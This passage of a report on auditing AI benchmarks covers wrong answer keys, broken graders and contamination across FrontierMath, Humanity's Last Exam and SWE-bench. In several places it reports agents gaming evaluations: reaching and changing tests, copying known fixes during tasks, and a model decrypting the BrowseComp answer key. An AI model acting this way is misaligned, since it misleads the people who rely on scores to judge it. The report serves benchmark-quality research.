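Agreement among models on an option that contradicts the key can also indicate a faulty question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 failed 160 questions, and the key was right on most of these. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option against the key, and six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

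### FrontierMath's corrections

FrontierMath shows that even a careful team's estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far from the truth. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites the organisation's original estimate that 7% of problems had errors, which included fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or the script that checks answers. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, describes the early work as human quality reviews and gives a slightly lower figure of about 5%.

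In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The organisation believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a full human review before releasing new scores. It published the corrected version on 12 June:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
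|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 affected problems are 42% of the original 350, six times the first estimate. The first reviewers must have overlooked most of the errors or counted far fewer things as errors, because chance in sampling can't explain a gap that large. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a random sample of 30 would contain two or fewer faulty ones only about once in 50,000 draws.

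Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 at a high-effort setting scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the corrections and 72.5% after.

That rise is about as large as the corrections could produce. A score of 35% on 50 problems is about 18 correct. If the model also passed all 12 corrected problems, it would have 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%. So either it had already been solving nearly all of those 12 problems and was marked wrong because of the key, or part of the rise came from a new run or different settings. Digital Applied took the two figures from different reports and warns that the comparison is only a rough guide.

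When correcting a benchmark leaves the rankings unchanged, the original scores still show which model is better at mathematics, but they can misstate how much a model can do. GPT-5.5's score on research-level mathematics had been roughly half as high as it should have been. Corrections can also change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions. Leading models score so close together on GSM8K that a few wrong answer keys can decide their order.

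### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions. They tested submitted questions on leading models and kept those that the models failed. This filter made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submissions have a wrong key, and that models fail all of these and 20% of the rest. The filter keeps 50 questions with wrong keys and 190 others, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

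In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. It had used an AI agent to search the scientific literature and asked human experts to check a sample of the agent's findings. FutureHouse also criticised the exam's original review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

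The exam's creators responded with their own reviews. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 15% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health. These reviews measured expert disagreement, while the original criticism was based on conflicts with published papers. Neither proves that an answer is wrong, since papers conflict with each other and an expert who disagrees with the key may be mistaken. But even the creators' lower figures are large enough to matter when leading models are a few points apart.

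Others have since tried to remove or correct the exam's faulty questions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that had passed its checks. In 2026, a separate team published HLE-Verified, which kept only about a quarter of the original questions unchanged, revised a little under half, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. The uncertain label is useful because reviewers who have to choose between "right" and "wrong" will sometimes guess.

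### Errors that reviewers and models miss

Expert reviewers also miss errors. Yue and Vance found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not accounted for, and the expert who checked GSM8K for Truong and colleagues found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. An auditor can estimate the share of errors that reviewers miss by planting known errors among the tasks. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones, and an observed error rate of 4% suggests a true rate of about 5.3%. This works only if the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones.

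Neither response statistics nor a vote among models will identify an error in the answer key if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. This can happen when a widespread misconception misleads both the person who wrote the answer and the models that learned from similar text. Models may also have memorised the published key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* raises the possibility of memorisation because some models gave the official answer even when it was wrong.

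An audit aimed at hard questions misses errors in the tasks that models passed. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on the 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of the most difficult ones. Claude judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed.

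All 12 models had passed another 1,448 questions. If an auditor checked 60 of these at random and found no faulty keys, as many as about 6% of the 1,448, or 87 questions, could still have faulty keys. That is more than Claude flagged among the questions that every model missed.

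## Checking graders and task environments

Solving a task again and comparing the answer with the key works less well when the model must write software or act in a simulated environment, because such tasks rarely have only one right result. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so the grader has to examine what the code does. It usually runs software tests, short programs that check how other code behaves, or inspects the environment after the model finishes.

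Suppose the school wants an AI agent to buy its pencils. The instructions read "Order enough pencils for 30 pupils, one each", and the environment is a simulated online shop that sells boxes of 12. The reference solution is a script that orders three boxes, and the tests read the shop's order records. An auditor has to check that the instructions, reference solution, tests and environment all agree. They can conflict in several ways:

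| Parts in conflict | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests | The tests require the delivery note "Class 4", which the instructions never mention | Correct orders fail |
| Instructions and tests | The tests check only that an order exists | An agent that orders one box passes |
| Reference solution and tests | The script places three separate orders, but the tests look for one order of three boxes | Even the reference solution fails |
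| Reference solution and environment | After an update, the shop sells boxes of 8, but the script and tests still use three boxes | An agent that correctly orders four boxes fails |
| Instructions and environment | The payment page no longer loads | No agent can complete the task |

### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when the grader passes a result that doesn't do what the instructions asked. A false failure occurs when it fails a result that does. Together they determine how far a score is from the truth:

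observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a

Here p is the share of tasks that the model really completes, f is the share of correct results that fail, and a is the share of incorrect results that pass.

Datacurve, which makes a programming benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often the tests in a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, misgrade solutions. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests failed 24% of correct solutions and passed 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that really solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, and one that solves 70% would score 56%, so the gap between them would shrink from ten points to about seven. A model that solves 26% would get about the right score, because the two kinds of error would cancel out.

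Datacurve reported much lower rates, 1.1% and 0.3%, for its own benchmark. It stood to benefit from that result, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The formula also assumes the rates are the same for every model, which may not be true.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known faults of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. An agentic benchmark is one whose tasks take several steps or require the model to run commands. The team studied 17 such benchmarks, most of them in use at leading AI companies, and applied the checklist to ten. The checklist separates two conditions:

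- **Task validity** means that a model can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark's creators want to measure. If the pencil agent can find the reference script in a folder and run it, the task fails this condition.
- **Outcome validity** means that a result passes if, and only if, the model completed the task. If an order for one box passes, the grader fails this condition.

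To check task validity, an auditor asks whether the instructions specify tool versions, whether the environment is reset between tasks, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether anyone has shown that the task is solvable. The checks for outcome validity depend on the grader. For example, the auditor checks whether an agent could pass a text-matching grader by listing every possible answer, or whether anyone has measured an AI judge's accuracy.

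A third part of the checklist covers reporting. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. For several of them, Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much a fault changed the scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible requests by leaving the bookings unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
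| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can reach and change the tests | An agent could score 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary in their values but not in their shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| CVE-Bench, computer security | For one type of attack, the grader looked for a trace of the attempt instead of its effect | Success overstated by 32.5 points |
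| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| WebArena, website tasks | Irrelevant extra text doesn't count against a response, and an AI judge passes some empty ones | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |

Some of the simulated customers in τ-bench ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rule and refuses, leaving the bookings unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves them unchanged, so the grader passes both. This do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model. The scale therefore effectively starts at 38%, and a score of 40% could reflect almost no ability. However, 38% is not the share of false passes in every agent's results, since a competent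 agent passes those tasks by correctly refusing the requests.

The checklist can miss a great deal. Reviewers gave a benchmark one point for each check it satisfied, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, got all ten points for task validity. It also got the point for having verified its tests. The stated reason was that the tests came directly from software projects and that the paper mentioned no verification process, which would better support a zero. Seven months later, OpenAI reported that dozens of the benchmark's tasks were nearly impossible to pass.

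### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, and the changed code has to pass both. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' own fix. The "pass-to-pass" tests check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

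The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one fix, so the tests can depend on details specific to that fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores a setting. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers later chose, in a discussion the model never sees.

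To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated either problem 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. The reviewers objected to the issue description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and the filter removed 68.3% of all tasks reviewed. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as it could.

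GPT-4o's score with the best available harness rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise came from the new benchmark's larger share of easy tasks. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed tasks that were impossible rather than just hard.

A rule that lets one reviewer out of three reject a task should remove nearly all the faulty ones, at the cost of some good ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still puts the error rate at 5–10%. The second review found more. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious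 flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. The issue is a request to add type hints, which are a programmer's notes about what kind of data each variable holds, to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python programs. The project's developers solved this partly by writing a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports the function before running any tests. A model that writes a working solution but calls its function `read_type_hint` therefore fails the task, because the import fails and its diagrams are never tested.

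The second kind of fault appears in sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library. The developers' change fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model contains only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an automated check that found a mismatch between the issue and the developers' change in 13.6% of the benchmark's tasks.

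If OpenAI's judgments are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (16.4%) are flawed. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for how often a model failed them, and faulty tasks are overrepresented among failures. The model consistently passed the other 362, so few of those can be close to impossible.

Those 362 tasks may have the opposite fault of being too easy to pass because their tests are weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project called SWE-ABS that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and all 30 entries changed rank. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incorrect solutions passed on 5.2% of tasks. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first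 is a share of solutions and the second a share of tasks. Some of the stronger tests may also have been too strict.

The first reviewers probably missed the 82 tasks because it is hard to foresee every valid solution to a problem in unfamiliar code. OpenAI gave them time to learn each project but didn't require earlier experience with it. The later reviewers had an easier job because they examined tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised parts of the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

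### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from the recorded changes in software projects. Its public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each task includes a list of requirements as well as the description, to avoid hidden requirements. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it and withdrew the recommendation.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the projects' files, and a researcher then made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and reached their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

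| Stage | Tasks | Share of the public set |
|---|---|---|
| Public set | 731 | 100% |
| The filter flagged | 286 | 39.1% |
| The agent-assisted review judged broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| The engineers judged broken | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two results. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

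The Decoder also reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI calculated that figure from the types of fault the agents had identified, so it doesn't measure how often the reviews agreed on whether a task was broken. The totals of 200 and 249 add up to 163 more than 286, so the reviews must have agreed that at least 163 tasks, or 22% of the benchmark, were broken.

#### The tasks that nobody reviewed closely

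Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged, so the reviewers could correct the filter's false alarms but could not find the broken tasks it missed. The estimates of 27.4% and 34.1% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were broken, that would add about 45 tasks and raise the estimates to 33% and 40%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have narrowed the uncertainty. If the engineers had checked 100 and found none broken, the true rate among the 445 could still have been as high as 3.7%, or only about 16 tasks.

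The filter probably missed weak tests more often than other faults, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes has none. The two reviews also differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

#### Other audits and repairs

OpenAI had a reason to find fault with this benchmark. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it, while a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 80.3%. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's article about the audit includes a reply from Scale AI.

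But other groups also found many broken tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revised version whose makers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a larger revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642. The 66% isn't an error rate comparable to OpenAI's 30%. The team's two audits flagged only 200 tasks, so it changed many that neither had flagged, and some repairs may have made little difference to scores.

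*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports two audits. One compared each task's instructions, tests and other files, and flagged 161 tasks. The other ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had an AI judge attribute each failure to the model or to the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the file comparison had missed, so about a fifth of all flagged tasks were found only by running them.

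OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models instead of taking them from old projects. This should help, but *TestJack* (2026), an audit of several programming benchmarks, found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had underspecified instructions, even though the creators had written them from scratch. Vague instructions don't always lead to wrong grades. One of these tasks could be read in two ways, but the official tests checked only a case where both readings gave the same result. This may explain how DeepSWE can have so many vague tasks but, according to Datacurve, so few false failures.

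### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

Models can pass some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks counted as broken. If every broken task were impossible to pass, a perfect model would score 73% by the agent-assisted count or 66% by the engineers' count, but Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, with about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the agent-assisted count, or 105 of the 249 in the engineers' count. Datacurve's figures conflict with the same score, because a perfect model would score only 76% if the tests rejected 24% of its correct solutions.

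Broken tasks are therefore not all impossible, and a model can pass one in at least three ways.

Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass because they don't check the missing parts. The engineers counted about 69 tasks in which weak tests were the main fault, and a strong model would probably pass nearly all of those.

**Exposure to solutions.** A model may have seen the developers' fix in its training data, or it may find a copy during the test. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran SWE-Bench Pro, it found that agents could sometimes reach existing fixes from inside the task environment. CAIS closed the routes it knew about, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that more powerful models might find others. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions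 in this way. Better tests wouldn't catch this, because the copied code may be correct. The fault is in task validity, because the model passed without solving the problem.

**Guesses at hidden requirements.** A model that knows a project's conventions may guess a function name that the tests require but the task doesn't state. If the instructions have two reasonable readings, the model has about an even chance of picking the one that the tests require. An apparent guess may also be partly memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced that setting.

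By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, 69 have weak tests and 180 have other faults. Claude Fable 5 passed 587 tasks, so even if it passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, these explanations have to account for 36 passes among the remaining 180, or 20% of them. If it passed all the tasks with weak tests but only 90% of the sound ones, that rises to 84 of the 180, or 47%. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, and they aren't evidence that the model used a shortcut. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish separate results for the sound tasks, which would show how many of the model's passes came from the others.

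A high score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. Once the leading models pass nearly all the sound tasks, much of the difference between their scores comes from how well they guess or recall what the broken tasks require.

### Differences between environments

Even sound tasks can give different scores in different environments. CAIS ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro with two harnesses: Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

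| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Score reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The smallest model gained almost 15 points from the change of harness, and the largest gained about 4. The mini model scored slightly higher than the nano model with one harness and slightly lower with the other. These scores therefore measure a model together with its harness, so an auditor comparing two models should either use the same harness for both or state that the comparison is between two complete products. Developers' own figures can be lower than outside measurements. Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, while CAIS measured 56.7% with Terminus-2.

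Computing resources can also affect results. If a harness stops every task after ten minutes, a slow but correct solution fails, and a solution that passes one day can fail the next because the computer is busy. CAIS published its settings, which gave every task the same processing power and memory and allowed up to 100 minutes for the agent and another 100 for the tests. Auditors should look for this information and treat an unreported time limit as seriously as an unreported prompt.

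### Control runs

An auditor can detect many of these faults without testing any AI model. In a control run, the auditor submits a result whose correct grade is already known and checks whether the grader gives that grade. For the pencil agent, four control runs would cover most of the problems:

| What the auditor submits | Expected grade | What the opposite grade suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, which orders three boxes | Pass | The reference solution, tests and environment don't agree |
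| An empty answer | Fail | An agent can pass by doing nothing |
| A deliberately wrong answer, such as an order for two boxes | Fail | The tests are too weak |
| A different correct solution, such as an order for two boxes and another for one | Pass | The tests are too strict |

Benchmark developers can use control runs to decide which tests to include. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, an agent has to recreate a program that it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that Meta kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it.

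*Auditing DeepSWE* points out that when the reference solution fails, two parts of the task contradict each other, and the maintainer has to work out which one is at fault. The auditor should also run the reference solution several times. If it passes 19 times out of 20, the test results vary by chance, because of either the tests or the environment, and a perfect model would fail about 5% of its attempts at such tasks.

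An empty answer should pass only when the right response is to change nothing, as with the forbidden requests in τ-bench. Even then, the grader should require evidence that the agent understood the request, such as a message giving the customer the correct reason for the refusal. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a do-nothing agent's score beside the models' scores. None of the benchmarks in the table of measured effects had included this score in its results.

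Deliberately wrong answers are useful for checking a grader only if they are plausible. Nearly any test will reject an order for no pencils, but an order for two boxes is a mistake that a real agent might make. SWE-ABS generated plausible but wrong solutions, then wrote tests to reject them.

The reference solution, an empty answer and a wrong answer can all get the expected grades even when the tests are far too strict. In pylint-4551, the developers' fix contains the function `get_annotation` and passes, while an empty answer and a wrong one both fail. Only a correct solution with a different function name exposes the problem. To find false failures, an auditor therefore has to write at least one alternative solution, or take one from a model's failed attempts and confirm that it works.

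*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training AI agents. Two AI models carried out the audit. To establish a false failure, they had to produce a valid alternative fix and show that the tests reject it. To establish a false pass, they needed an example on which an accepted solution gives the wrong result. The audit found false failures in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. Both models confirmed 963 of these, and only one confirmed the other 128.

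The team then tried to repair some of the tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. A repair counted as successful if it didn't give away the solution and the task passed when audited again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

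## Testing whether models have seen the answers

A benchmark with a correct key and sound tests can still give a misleading score if a model has already seen the answers. Exposure can happen in several ways:

- The benchmark's tasks were in the model's training data.
- The training data had no copy of the task but included a discussion of its solution, such as the release notes for a bug fix.
- The model found the answer during the test, as some models did when they copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' histories.
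- The developer repeatedly tuned the model against the benchmark's scores, for example by training on similar problems or keeping whichever version scored highest.

Tuning needs no leak at all. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls it "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only for test tasks that enter training.

A search of the training data won't reveal an answer that the model looked up during the test, so the auditor also has to read the test logs. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a report by Anthropic, describes such a case in BrowseComp, a test of web research. On 11 of 1,266 problems, the model's answers came from benchmark materials it had found. In two runs, it worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the code and decrypted the answer key.

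### Why exposure does not show inflation

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 pencil problems were in a model's training data, and the model solves all 300. Exposure added two points to its score if it could have solved 280 of them anyway, and 20 points if it could have solved only 100. A search of the training data would find the same 300 problems in both cases.

*EvalSafetyGap* points out that exposure to an exact copy, a paraphrase, a solution template or repeated public discussion may each affect scores differently.

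In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched its training data for CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. Its staff then altered 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably helped it little. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored higher on the altered items, which may therefore have been slightly easier. That could hide a small effect of memorisation.

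### Five tests for exposure

| Test | What the auditor needs | Sign of exposure | Causes of false alarms | Causes of missed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for overlaps | The training data and the tasks | A long passage matches | Stock phrases, or a source that both quote | Paraphrases and translations |
| Marker string | The string, and the model without web search | The model reproduces the string | Pages that discuss the string but contain no tasks | Copies of the tasks without the string |
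| Verbatim recall | The model and the original tasks | The model supplies details it could not infer | Guessable details, or hints in the prompt | Refusals, or knowledge the model can use but not recite |
| Before and after the cutoff | Dated tasks and the date when training data ends | Scores fall after that date by more than chance | Later tasks are harder | Later tasks are easier, or the date is wrong |
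| New equivalents | Enough unseen tasks of matched difficulty | Scores are lower on the new tasks by more than chance | New tasks are harder | New tasks are easier, or the model found them during the test |

### Overlaps and marker strings

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a typical search for benchmark items in the training data of an open-source family of models. The developers' software splits each item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage. It looks in every training document for a run of eight matching tokens (words or parts of words), then extends the match as far as possible. A document that contains the whole item scores higher than one that contains only the question, and the developers remove every document that scores 0.85 or more. They raised the minimum match from five tokens to eight, which reduces false alarms from common phrases but misses more partial copies.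 They acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls tasks with the same meaning in different words "semantic duplicates".

Outsiders can run this search only if the developer publishes the training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran it for software that detects hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, searching one product's published data for the first 80 characters of each attack in a benchmark. The paper describes the result as a lower bound because the search finds only verbatim copies.

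When a model's training data is private, an outsider can search the web for the test questions instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) had GPT-5 judge the pages that a Google search returned. GPT-5 was correct on 86% of the questions it flagged as contaminated, but it missed many other contaminated questions.

Different methods can give very different estimates of contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8% of its MMLU questions by searching the web and in 72.5% by probing models' behaviour. The paper attributes the gap to training data that search engines can't reach, but the probes may also have counted good guesses as memorisation.

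Marker strings are easier to check. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the marker string in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

A model that can reproduce BIG-bench's canary string may never have seen a BIG-bench task, because other benchmarks reuse the string and it appears in blog posts about evaluation. Google has also confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the tasks, because someone may have copied them to another page without it.

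### Recall of SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change the tested model's instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 then adapted its approach.

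GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, so it knew what to ask for. But it could also give the answer away. If GPT-5 asked whether a fix had added a check for a missing password and the model agreed, the model would have shown no memory at all. OpenAI therefore had another judge check each "strong" case to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Its staff also reviewed by hand the examples they published:

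| Model | What GPT-5 revealed | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The ID and part of the description, about a missing username | The exact new condition, which also covers a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID, the subject of the change, and that a comment stood above the changed code | The file, the function, the comment and the old code, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Only the ID | Details of the description and the official fix, including the new rule for valid usernames |

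The Gemini example is the strongest because the prompt contained almost no information the model could use. The Claude example is weaker than it looks because the model could have learned the lines it quoted from the project's public code, which contained them until the official fix deleted them.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of this. It also didn't report a control run on tasks newer than the models, where any "strong" label would have been a false alarm.

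OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks. If it solved all 31 from memory, that added 6.2 percentage points to its score. This estimate is rough, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped on other tasks. GPT-5.2 may have learned about one of the solutions from the release notes of Django, a web framework, without seeing the benchmark.

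A probe can give the model less information about the task. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified issue piece by piece, without the fix, and check the model's responses for details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%.

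The larger figure should be treated with caution because the experts' categories of evidence include file and function names, which a model can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models identified the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. The 76% is evidence of exposure only to the extent that it exceeds what models can achieve by guessing.

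### Other signs of memory

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received some solved examples and a question, then kept writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out other tasks from the same test in order and reproduced a typing error. A task counted as leaked only if the model's output matched the full question, any options and the reference answer. ERNIE leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% and under 1%, respectively.

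A long exact match that a model could not have copied from the prompt is very strong evidence that it has seen the answer, but even this test can give false alarms. All four models tested "leaked" 13–14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can write one from the other. The strict rule also misses some exposure. ERNIE leaked only 6% of HumanEval+, which has largely the same problems as HumanEval but revised reference solutions.

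When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every task with a detected leak as failed, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The lower figure is a cautious score rather than an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve problems it has also memorised.

An auditor can hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried a test of this kind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models succeeded less often on newly generated questions than on older benchmarks, but they sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

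Statistical detectors look for fainter signs of exposure, such as a model assigning unusually high probabilities to a benchmark's words. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One detector flagged ordinary differences between two sets of text as exposure. Another needed more text than a benchmark usually contains. The third, CoDeC, gave high scores both to text that a model had trained on and to similar text from the same source that it hadn't trained on.

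*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reports better results for a detector that needs only a model's responses. The detector identified 116 of 129 datasets that models had seen and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they hadn't. But CoDeC identified 110 of the 129 in the same comparison, so recognising whole datasets doesn't show that a detector can tell whether a model saw a benchmark's test questions or only its training questions.

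### When a test finds nothing

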